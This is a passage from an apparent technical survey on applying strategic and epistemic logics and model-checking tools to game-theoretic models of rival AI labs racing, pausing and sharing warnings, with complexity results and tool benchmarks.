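In economics, a *mechanism* is a set of rules designed so that self-interested participants will produce a desired result. In one well-known auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it, whatever the others bid. A mechanism with this property is *strategy-proof*.

*Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) expresses such properties in a version of Strategy Logic with numerical values and knowledge operators. The participants' valuations are private, and a program can check the formulas in polynomial space. The 2023 Bayesian work added probabilities for what each participant privately knows.

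A mechanism could also make A's warnings reliable by imposing a fine f on A for warning of a danger that did not exist. When there is no danger, A gets 3 by telling the truth and 4 − f by giving a false alarm that B believes. A fine of at least 1 therefore makes honest warnings an equilibrium, in which the labs pause together under danger and continue together otherwise. If an investigator exposes only one false alarm in four, the fine must be at least 4. B never learns whether there was danger, so somebody else has to find out and collect the fine. As before, the good equilibrium is not the only one, because B could ignore every warning.

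A program may be able to find such rules as well as check them. *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, by Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, treats mechanism design as constructing a game that satisfies a formula of quantitative Strategy Logic. The designer can give a partial or a complete specification.

Most of this work concerns auctions. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) covers bidders who follow simple rules in repeated advertising auctions. *Formal Verification of Diffusion Auctions* (2025) covers auctions that give participants incentives to tell others about the sale, a problem a little closer to disclosure between labs. Rival developers have no equivalent of an auction's written rules or the auctioneer who enforces them, so a modeller would first have to assume an authority that can impose the fine.

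A model checker's results also hold only for the types and payoffs in its model. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) instead uses computer-checked proofs, which can cover a whole class of cases but usually require a person to guide them.

### Is equilibrium the right standard?

Critics of equilibrium analysis can point to two weaknesses in the two-lab model. When the danger is common knowledge, the model has two pure equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. The definition also covers only departures by a single lab, so joint continuation counts as stable even though both labs would gain by changing course together.

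Game theorists have proposed stricter standards, such as *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, which must still be an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Suppose A moves first and B sees the move. If B plans to continue whatever A does, A's best reply is to continue, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if A paused, B would do better by pausing too, so it would not carry out its plan. Subgame perfection therefore leaves only the joint pause. *Rational Synthesis* (2009) points out that the original Strategy Logic could not express this requirement because it could not quantify over histories, and the paper adds variables for them. Subgame perfection excludes no further equilibria when the labs choose at the same moment, because there is no later history to test.

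Repeating the game makes the first weakness worse. Abate and colleagues note that the *folk theorems*, classic results about repeated games, also apply to rational verification. Suppose the labs play the prisoner's dilemma endlessly and see each other's choices. Each can then follow the strategy of pausing until the other continues, and continuing forever after that. A lab that breaks the pause gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later round, so the joint pause becomes an equilibrium if the labs care enough about the future. Both labs continuing in every round also remains an equilibrium.

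In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept introduced by the game theorist Robert Aumann, a mediator recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. If the danger is common knowledge, a mediator could recommend that both labs pause, and each would follow the advice. But every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the definition alone does not rule out both labs continuing. In practice, labs facing several equilibria need a trusted source of recommendations. A mediator would not help in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by continuing, whatever the other has been told.

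Cooperative standards address the second weakness. Huang and van der Meyden give a formula for the *perfect cooperative equilibrium*, in which each player does at least as well as it could if the other player always chose its own best reply. Abate and colleagues discuss the *core*, the set of outcomes from which no group can depart in a way that benefits all its members. In their main version, the departure must benefit every member no matter what the remaining agents do.

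| Standard, with danger commonly known | Original payoffs | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium (pure) | both pause; both continue | both continue |
| Perfect cooperative equilibrium | both pause | both pause; both continue |
| Core | both pause | both pause |

For yes-or-no goals, the core is never empty, and ATL* can express it. Najib explains that the usual formula does not carry over to average payoffs because the thresholds in his logic are fixed numbers. A group with a yes-or-no goal departs to turn failure into success, but a group with payoffs must improve on what its members get in the outcome being tested, and a fixed number cannot refer to that outcome. He suggests combining payoff terms with the named strategies of Strategy Logic.

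The last row of the table shows that every core outcome avoids exposure, even in the prisoner's dilemma. But the core assumes that groups can make binding agreements, while Nash equilibrium assumes that they cannot. Amodei objected in Davos that an agreement between the United States and its adversaries would be very hard to enforce. If he is right, those countries can expect the outcomes in the Nash row, and the core shows what they could gain if agreements were enforced.

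## Do the results of economic models of AI races carry over into these logics?

Whether rival developers have reason to pause depends on their payoffs, and the payoffs in the two-lab model are invented. Economists have instead derived payoffs from assumptions about how profits and risks grow as AI systems become more capable. If their conclusions could be expressed in a logic, a program could check them on particular cases.

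The two fields have had little contact. Logicians have mostly applied their methods to problems such as voting protocols, auctions and robots, while the formal work on AI races is mostly game theory. The literature reviews in *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, cite no study that model-checks rival AI developers in a logic of strategy or knowledge. Economists could easily have missed one, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

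### A race in which stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and disappears once both firms have stopped.

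The *hazard rate* λ measures this risk: over a very short time Δ, disaster strikes with a probability of about λΔ. Suppose both firms have reached technology level t. Let m(t) be the proportional rate at which a firm's profits would grow if it continued while its rival stayed at t. Continuing is worthwhile for the firm, on this optimistic assumption about its rival, as long as m(t) is greater than λ(t). The level at which m(t) first falls to λ(t) is a ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no equilibrium goes past it if the firms see each other's decisions at once and it is common knowledge that both are rational:

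1. If only one firm is still developing at the ceiling, it stops, because the risk now outweighs the extra profit even though its rival is standing still.
2. If both are still developing, either can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too.
3. A firm does better by stopping than by continuing alongside its rival, since the rival's progress would cut its profits and prolong the risk.

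With more than two firms, the argument requires more levels of knowledge. A firm that stops must know that the others will see it stop. It must also know that each of the others knows that the rest would see that firm stop, and so on down to the last firm.

Competition raises the ceiling on technology. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially with technology. The ceiling is about 1.0 if the firms split the market equally whoever is ahead, and about 3.5 if their shares depend on their relative position with a sensitivity of 1. The ceiling therefore limits the danger but does not make the outcome safe.

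If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay, each firm wants to stop second. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. If detection is fast and payoffs and risk meet some conditions, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The expected distance past the ceiling is then at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

The required speed depends on the payoffs. In a numerical example where disaster occurs after one unit of time on average, racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units. The limit is this high because a permanent joint stop is worth about 8.5 times as much to each firm as racing. In the same example, a higher hazard or stronger rivalry makes stopping easier to sustain, because both lower the value of an endless race more than they lower the value of stopping first.

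### The same race with four levels

To check such a race with a program, we need a finite version. Suppose labs A and B start at level 0. In each round, a lab that has not halted chooses to advance one level, up to level 3, or to halt for good. The labs avoid disaster with probability 1 if the leader ends at level 0 or 1, 1/2 if it ends at level 2, and 1/4 if it ends at level 3. If there is no disaster, a lab earns 6, plus 2 for every level it is ahead or minus 2 for every level it is behind. The table gives A's expected payoff, and B's is the mirror image.

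| A's final level | B ends at 0 | B ends at 1 | B ends at 2 | B ends at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

In continuous time, a firm can respond to a rival's stop before its own technology has advanced. This is impossible in a model with rounds, because a lab that halts while its rival advances is already one level behind when the rival finds out. To imitate perfect monitoring, we therefore need an extra rule that if only one lab halts, the other may change its mind before it advances.

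A program can then solve the game backwards:

- At level 2, a lab that halts gets 3, because its rival sees this and prefers 3 to the 2 it would get by advancing. If both labs advance, each gets 1.5, so they halt.
- At level 1, a lab that halts gets 6, because its rival prefers 6 to 4. If both advance, they will halt at level 2 and get 3, so they halt at level 1.
- At level 0, a lab that halts gets 4, because its rival would rather advance and get 8. If both advance, they get 6, so they do.

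Every subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore ends with both labs at level 1, which is the ceiling in this version. The labs stop because of their payoffs, and neither can make the other stop, so an ATL formula about A's abilities would not reveal this outcome.

Without the extra rule, a lab finds out about a halt one level too late. Once both labs have reached level 1, they either halt there or go on and halt at level 2 in any pure-strategy equilibrium. If the news takes two levels to arrive, racing to level 3 is also an equilibrium, because a lab that halted alone would get at most 1, compared with 1.5 for racing. The small model thus reproduces the economists' main findings about delay, though only for these particular numbers.

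### "Stop if and only if the rival stops" as a formula

Fudenberg and Koh describe two phases of the race. When risk is low, a firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. When risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. The formula (halted_A ↔ halted_B) is not enough to express this second preference, because it is also true when both firms race to the end, whatever they prefer.

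Strategy Logic can express the preference if the states carry payoffs. Label each state with u_A, the payoff A would get if both labs went no further. A's strategy x is a best reply to B's strategy z, looking one step ahead, if A cannot reach any higher payoff by switching:

Best_A(x, z) = ⋀_v (∃y (A, y)(B, z) X (u_A ≥ v) → (A, x)(B, z) X (u_A ≥ v))

Here v runs through all the payoffs in the table. The claim about A then becomes:

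∀x ∀z (Best_A(x, z) → (A, x)(B, z) X (halted_A ↔ halted_B))

The formula means that whatever B does, every best reply for A is to do the same. Without the extra rule, it is false when both labs are at level 0, because if B halts, A does better by advancing (8 against 6). It is true when both are at level 1 or level 2. A program that evaluated the formula throughout the graph would therefore find where competition gives way to coordination.

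The finite version leaves out continuous time, the hazard rate and discounting. Time moves in steps, and the size of a step affects the result, as the extra rule shows. There is no hazard rate because the payoffs already include the chance of disaster. Without discounting, a profit earned late counts as much as one earned early, though the discounted version of Strategy Logic could restore part of this.

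It also loses generality, because the theorem about the ceiling covers every profit function and hazard rate that satisfies the paper's assumptions. Checking individual graphs could reveal an error in an example or a surprising equilibrium, but could not prove the theorem.

### Why faster detection can make things worse

The proof of the ceiling assumes each firm is sure that its rival will respond rationally to a stop. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that think their rival might never stop, whatever it sees. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. In their numerical example, measured against current profits, a firm gets 10 if both stop now, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

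Rational firms could end the race in two ways. They could agree to stop at the same moment, but each would then be tempted to continue until it had confirmed that the other had stopped. Or one could stop first and hope that the other is rational and will follow when it finds out. Faster detection undermines stopping together because it reduces the downside of waiting for confirmation. It also makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival would respond sooner.

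The paper's formulas give the following results for this example. The last column assumes that each firm believes there is an 8.3 per cent chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3 per cent trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% | stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | every equilibrium races forever |
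| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% | racing forever is no longer certain |

The first row is an example of the paper's middle zone of trust. With less trust, the firms are in the low zone, where they race to ruin in every equilibrium. With more, they are in the high zone, where stopping first is worthwhile and endless racing by both firms is not an equilibrium. The middle zone disappears when detection is fast, as in the last two rows. Shortening the delay from 4 to 1 therefore removes the only safe equilibrium, and shortening it again to 0.5 restores some chance that the firms will stop.

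The improvement in the last row is small. In that case, the paper guarantees only that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most 90 per cent. With the same delay and 50 per cent trust, this upper limit falls below 1 per cent, so monitoring is a poor substitute for trust when trust is low.

The logics can express much of this in a finite version. A chance move at the start decides whether each firm is rational, and neither firm can distinguish states that differ only in its rival's type. A firm that stops first relies on its rival's ability to respond to what it sees, which corresponds to Goranko and Ju's reactive operator. But the size of each zone depends on probabilities and payoffs, so we would need Probabilistic Strategy Logic or something similar to find where the zones begin. The limits on checking agents with imperfect information and perfect recall also apply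 to a long race in which the firms remember everything they have observed.

### Hidden capabilities and the threat to resume

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can slow down, pause and start again. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Once its capability is above the threshold, the hazard stays the same or rises as the gap widens. Two firms are *pacing* if they advance exactly as fast as the threshold.

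Let α be the proportional gain in a firm's profit from each unit of its own capability, and β the proportional loss from each unit of its rival's, with α greater than β. The *effective hazard* is a constant rate that summarises the risk of a race that starts at the threshold. Two of the three cases that follow resemble states of the two-lab model.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria | Similar state in the two-lab model |
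|---|---|---|
| below (1 − g)(α − β) | racing, but no permanent pacing from the threshold | n: both labs do better if both continue |
| from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | both racing and pacing | d: each lab does best by matching its rival |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing, but not constant racing | none: a leading lab gains by slowing for a time even if its rival races |

The firms in this model care only about profits, so in the low-hazard case the risk is too small to deter them but may still be unacceptable to others. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also took society's losses into account.

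Now suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed lag L, until it deploys its models. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. In the middle case, with a capped hazard, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. In this equilibrium, each firm paces until it sees a breach, then races.

If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained is easy to calculate. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3, as in one of the paper's examples, pacing can be sustained at lags of up to 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and up to 0.61 when it is 0.9. Below a hazard of 0.5 no lag is short enough, and from 1 upwards pacing is possible at any lag. The time units are arbitrary, so these figures don't show how many weeks a real developer could keep its progress secret. Joint racing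 is also an equilibrium at every lag.

In this model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, earlier observation never makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that has been pacing can punish a breach by racing again, whereas a firm that has irreversibly stopped cannot. Firms in this model also never suspect that a rival is irrational. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside a developer could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators such access, but the access would help sustain pacing only if the evaluators' findings about capabilities reached the rival.

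A finite version could use a few capability levels and have each state record each lab's most recent moves, which the other lab can't yet see. The links ∼_A and ∼_B would then represent the lag, and each lab's strategy would have to be uniform. The labs wouldn't need unlimited memory, since the rule "pace until you see a breach" requires each to remember only whether it has seen one.

### Is it dangerous to know a rival's capability?

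Information can also increase risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. A winner with safety level s succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner succeeds, it gets 1 and its rivals each get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

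The teams might know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams neglect safety, so a disaster can happen only if even the strongest team is fairly weak. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader neglects safety when the runner-up is close behind. Either of these last two cases can be the more dangerous one, depending on the enmity between teams and the range of capabilities.

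Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only raises the probability of winning, and a *decisiveness* parameter sets by how much. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to win. In the model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, and knowing the rival's capability reduces the risk when luck plays a large part.

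This is consistent with the two-lab model, where telling B about the danger makes a joint pause possible. The information in that model is about a danger that threatens both labs equally, whereas Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues consider information about who is ahead. An evaluator's report on a rival's model could contain both kinds of information. Developers who want a pause would have reason to share evidence of danger and be more careful with evidence of relative capability.

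Epistemic logic represents the differences between the three information scenarios well, because the actions and payoffs stay the same and only the links between states change. A finite version would need a few levels of capability and safety, and probabilities for each lab's capability. But a formula is true or false in a single model, so no formula can express that public information is riskier than private information. A program would have to calculate the risk in each model, and a person would then compare the results.

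### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Evidence of danger can fail to produce a pause even if a developer shares it. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), two labs each have a private warning system, and they decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. The labs fear losing their position in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. A lab can also destroy trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it.

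In the two-lab model, B has the same reason to distrust A's warnings, because A profits if B believes a false alarm. If B could soon run the same test, a false alarm would not deceive it for long. With K_B, the logics can express what B would learn from its own test, but they need payoffs to express why B doubts a warning it cannot check.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about warnings. It models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that a limited disaster would do little to slow the race unless it also changed the players' payoffs, for example by leading governments to impose liability. Even common knowledge of the danger would not be enough in such a race. The two-lab model is more hopeful because it assumes that a lab does best by pausing under danger if its rival also pauses. So whether a warning can work depends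 on an assumption about payoffs that no epistemic formula can test.

### What one promise can achieve

Gan's prediction that the White House accord will not slow the race comes from a model in which each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. The labs face a common risk of catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize that usually goes to whoever arrives early. Each lab chooses its share once and keeps to it.

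Slowing down reduces the total hazard but delays the lab's arrival. When three labs race, each accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, or 8.3 per cent a month in Gan's terms. Under a rule that bound all three equally, a reduction of 0.25 per cent would make the month's delay worthwhile. Racing labs require a larger reduction because each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, and because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize. The accord changes neither, so each lab gains as much as before from speeding up.

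| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the best common pace, and its rivals adjust | 57% |
| All three must keep to the best common pace | 6% |
| Three labs race, but each must spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety instead of 5 | 54% |

The last row gives an idea of what audits could achieve if they led to more safety work. The risk falls, but by less than it otherwise would, because the labs also race faster. Gan finds that full and immediate publication of capabilities research would slow the labs to the common pace, because no lab could then get ahead. In practice, publication is delayed, leaves some research secret and also informs foreign rivals.

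These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, so the ranking of the policies deserves more weight than the sizes of the differences between them. Gan takes the 75 per cent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusts the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half of their computing on research. If racing carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent.

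Gan's labs would abandon a voluntary agreement to slow down, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms stop at the ceiling without one. Much of the difference comes from whether rivals can respond. Gan's labs choose a pace once, so a lab that speeds up faces no retaliation, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Anyone modelling the accord in logic would have to decide how soon each signatory could see and respond to a rival's acceleration, and that choice alone might determine the result.

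The number of labs also matters. In Gan's baseline, the risk is 53 per cent with two racing labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they reach artificial general intelligence. Checking a two-lab model with a program cannot reveal such an effect.

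### Which results carry over

In the table, "after discretisation" means that someone must first replace continuous quantities with a finite number of states.

| Result | Can a formula state it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that stops never resumes (*Racing to Ruin*) | as stated | ATL suffices: ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (halted_A → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G halted_A) |
| The accord leaves each lab free to race (Gan) | as stated | ATL describes the options that remain open to a lab |
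| At high risk, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does (*Racing to Ruin*) | after discretisation | Strategy Logic needs payoffs attached to the states |
| Firms that see each other at once stop by the ceiling (*Racing to Ruin*) | after discretisation | the formula needs ordered payoffs and variables for histories |
| Trust decides whether rational firms can stop (*Racing to Ruin*) | after discretisation | the logic must express the probability of each type and the expected payoffs |
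| Pacing survives a short enough lag (*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*) | after discretisation | the state must record hidden moves, and each lag needs its own check |
| Public information can be riskier than private information (Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues) | not in one formula | it compares two models, each of which a program could check after discretisation |
| The distance past the ceiling shrinks with the delay (*Racing to Ruin*) | no | it concerns a limit over infinitely many models |
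| Each added lab raises the hazard reduction that labs demand for a month's delay (Gan) | no | a formula names a fixed set of agents |

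## How large a model can be checked?

We can check the two-lab model by hand because it has only ten states. A race with more labs, several levels of capability and private test results needs a far larger model. With n independent yes-or-no facts, a model can have 2ⁿ states: 1,024 for ten facts, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. Computer scientists call this growth *state explosion*.

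Some combinations of facts never occur. In the two-lab model, there is either danger or no danger, and each lab has paused, continued or not yet chosen, which makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. Because the labs choose at the same moment, no run reaches the eight combinations where only one lab has chosen, which leaves ten.

The number of strategies grows even faster than the number of states. A lab that can tell m situations apart and choose between two actions in each has 2ᵐ uniform strategies without memory, so 100 situations allow about 10³⁰.

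### How hard is each logic to check?

Modellers rarely list states one by one. They write a compact description, with some variables and rules for how the variables change, and leave the program to work out the graph. The difficulty of checking a formula therefore depends on whether we measure it against the size of the graph or the size of the description. Theorists express it with complexity classes:

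- *P*: the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.
- *NP*: a program can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take a long search.
- *Δ₂P*: a program can solve the problem that quickly if a helper instantly answers any NP questions it asks.
- *PSPACE*: the memory needed grows no faster than a fixed power, but the running time may grow exponentially.
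- *EXP* and *2EXP*: the running time grows exponentially, or as an exponential of an exponential.
- *NEXP*: like NP, but with exponential time to check the proposed solution.
- *P^NEXP*: like Δ₂P, but the helper answers NEXP questions.
- *AEXP(poly)*: exponential time for a program that can also switch between "there is" and "for every", up to a fixed power of the input's size.

The table combines results collected by Malvone with those in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026). A dash marks a case that neither paper classifies.

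| Logic | Agents' information and memory | States listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | perfect information | P | PSPACE |
| ATL | perfect information | P | EXP |
| ATL* | perfect information, perfect recall | 2EXP | – |
| Strategy Logic | perfect information, perfect recall | beyond every fixed tower of exponentials | – |
| Coalition Logic, objective ability | imperfect information, no memory | P | PSPACE |
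| Coalition Logic, subjective ability | imperfect information, no memory | between NP and Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL | imperfect information, no memory | Δ₂P | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | imperfect information, no memory | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy Logic, with or without knowledge operators | imperfect information, no memory | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL, ATL* and Strategy Logic | imperfect information, perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

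Compact descriptions are harder to check because a description with n variables can represent 2ⁿ states. Imperfect information adds to the difficulty because a strategy without memory lists one action for each observation. A compact description can allow exponentially many observations, so even writing the strategy down may take exponential time.

Checking objective ability in Coalition Logic involves only the coalition's actions in the actual state. For subjective ability, the coalition's plan must also work in every state that some member cannot rule out, such as n when the actual state is d. If there are exponentially many such states, the complexity of even a one-step problem reaches P^NEXP.

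A paper by He and colleagues corrects an earlier result on checking imperfect-information ATL and ATL* on compact descriptions. Huang, Chen and Su claimed in 2015 that both problems are NEXP-complete, meaning that they are in NEXP and at least as hard as any other problem in it. He and colleagues found a mistake in each half of the proof. The argument for hardness used a formula about objective ability in one step, which can be checked in PSPACE. The argument for membership in NEXP used a method that switches repeatedly between "there is" and "for every", which establishes only the weaker upper bound AEXP(poly).

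The corrected class is P^NEXP, which accounts for formulas that combine several claims about ability, including claims that a coalition has *no* strategy. He and colleagues used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to help with their proofs, and the paper dates from October 2026, so other logicians have had little time to examine it. The correction makes little practical difference, since the worst cases in both classes take too much computation to solve.

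Checking ATL and ATL* falls in the same complexity classes whether agents have bounded memory or none, according to *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013). If each agent's memory must be finite but has no fixed limit, checking under imperfect information is still undecidable. A modeller can therefore let labs remember a fixed number of rounds, such as the last three, but not as many as they like.

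All these classes describe the worst case, and a particular model may be much easier to check. However, *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) reports that ATL with imperfect information has also proved difficult in practice.

### How the tools work

MCMAS is one of the best-known model checkers for systems of several agents. Its input language, ISPL, describes each agent by its variables, its actions, a protocol that determines which actions are available when, and rules for how the variables change. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) gives the example of a voter and a coercer. The voter chooses a candidate and then decides whether to give the coercer proof of the vote, and the coercer decides whether to punish the voter. With one voter and two candidates, the resulting graph has 11 states.

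MCMAS stores sets of states as *binary decision diagrams*. Each node in a diagram tests one yes-or-no variable. The variables are tested in a fixed order, and branches that lead to the same answers from then on are merged. Suppose ten binary digits record the capability of each of two labs, A and B, and the diagram stores the set of states in which the labs have the same capability. If the order alternates between A's digits and B's, the diagram has to keep track only of whether all the pairs so far have matched, and it needs about 30 nodes. If all of A's digits come first, it has to keep track of every one of them, and it needs more than a thousand nodes. Kurpiewski notes that MCMAS's speed depends heavily on such choices.

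MCMAS focuses on perfect information and is very inefficient at checking ATL when agents have imperfect information. Its extension MCMAS-SLK checks Strategy Logic with knowledge operators for agents with imperfect information and no memory.

STV, which Kurpiewski developed, approaches imperfect information by approximation. Instead of answering the original question directly, it answers an easier and a harder one:

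- The *upper bound* makes the coalition's task easier. One way to do this is to let its members see everything. If they still have no winning strategy, they have none with less information.
- The *lower bound* makes the task harder, for example by requiring the coalition to build its plan one step at a time. If it succeeds, it has a winning strategy.

The two answers settle the original question only if they agree. They disagree in the two-lab model with a message. The correct answer there is "yes", because the labs have a joint strategy for responding correctly to danger, and the upper bound is also "yes". But this lower bound is "no", because the labs cannot build that strategy one step at a time. STV can also shrink the model before checking it, by merging states or leaving out alternative orderings of independent events.

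Other tools are built for different problems. EVE, which Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues presented in 2018, analyses the equilibria of systems whose agents have temporal goals, a problem called rational verification. PRISM-games handles games with chance and rewards, but Kurpiewski reports that its strategies assume perfect information. VITAMIN is an open-source checker whose modular design lets researchers connect other programs to it.

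Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL*AS*, present what they describe as the first tool for the whole of ATL*. The tool assumes perfect information and perfect recall, and accepts input in a subset of ISPL. It translates the coalition's goal into an automaton, which tracks progress towards the goal, and combines this with the model to make a game between the coalition and everyone else. It then works out from which states the coalition wins. A faster version covers runs that end after finitely many steps, which would suit a race with a fixed number of rounds.

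### What the tools have managed

*Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) uses STV to study a network of personal AI modules arranged in a ring. Each module gathers data, trains a model and passes it to the next module, which can merge the received model with its own. In one scenario, an intruder poses as a module and lies about the quality of its model. The formulas are in ATL*, and the agents have imperfect information and no memory.

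| Agents | States | Transitions | Time to build the model | Time to check the first formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 886 | 2,007 | under 0.1 seconds | under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 79,806 | 273,548 | 28 seconds | 151 seconds |
| 4 | 6,538,103 | 29,471,247 | 21 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 5 | 93,581,930 | 623,680,431 | 2.2 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 6 | – | – | no result within the 8-hour limit | – |

The server had 96 processors and 991 gigabytes of memory. In every case that finished, the upper and lower bounds agreed. The intruder can keep at least one module's quality low, but has no strategy that is certain to keep every module's quality low. Kurpiewski and colleagues conclude that the design guarantees at least one good module, but the formula shows only that the intruder cannot be sure of preventing one. The honest modules could still fail by themselves, for example by gathering too little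 data.

A small graph can also be hard to check. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compared ATL*AS with MCMAS-SL[1G], a version of MCMAS for the one-goal fragment of Strategy Logic. In their test, several processes compete for a shared resource. The tools had to check whether each process can ensure that it never waits forever, assuming perfect information and perfect recall.

| Processes | States | ATL*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
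|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 seconds | 3.9 minutes |
| 5 | 113 | 6.9 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 6 | 257 | 21 seconds | 17 hours |

With six processes, the older tool took about 2,800 times as long as the newer one on the same 257 states. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the difference to smaller automata and a better method of solving the game. Longer formulas are also harder to check. In another of their tests, the model had only about 1,000 states, but they kept adding events that had to happen to the goal. Every program they used to translate the goal into an automaton ran out of resources once it listed 19 events.

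Decision diagrams can make checking simpler formulas much faster. On a model of a counter, the version of ATL*AS that listed every state took more than 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. The version with decision diagrams took less than an hour and a half for over three million states.

The same paper models an attacker and two defenders who compete for control of five servers. ATL*AS checked versions with over a million states in less than an hour. It then found the smallest budget that let the defenders stop the attacker from keeping control in a ten-step game. This was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule they used to judge how suspicious a server looked.

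The tool assumes that defenders can see everything an attacker does, but real defenders cannot. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli compensate by allowing a defender to take certain actions only when its observations are suspicious enough. However, the defender's choice among the remaining actions can still depend on facts that a real defender could not see. The budgets are therefore minimums, and defenders who lacked this information might need more.

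### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Checking a strategy is often much easier than finding one. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to suggest strategies and VITAMIN to check them. These are *natural strategies*, the ordered lists of rules described earlier. In the logic NatATL, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩^{≤k}γ means that C can ensure γ with rules whose total size is at most k. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with k, so trying them all soon becomes impossible.

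The procedure has four steps:

1. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B receives the graph, the coalition, the goal and the limit k, and proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition.
2. A program rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to actions that do not exist.
3. VITAMIN checks whether the proposed strategy stays within the limit and achieves the goal against everything the other agents might do.
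4. If the proposal fails, the language model can receive an explanation and try again.

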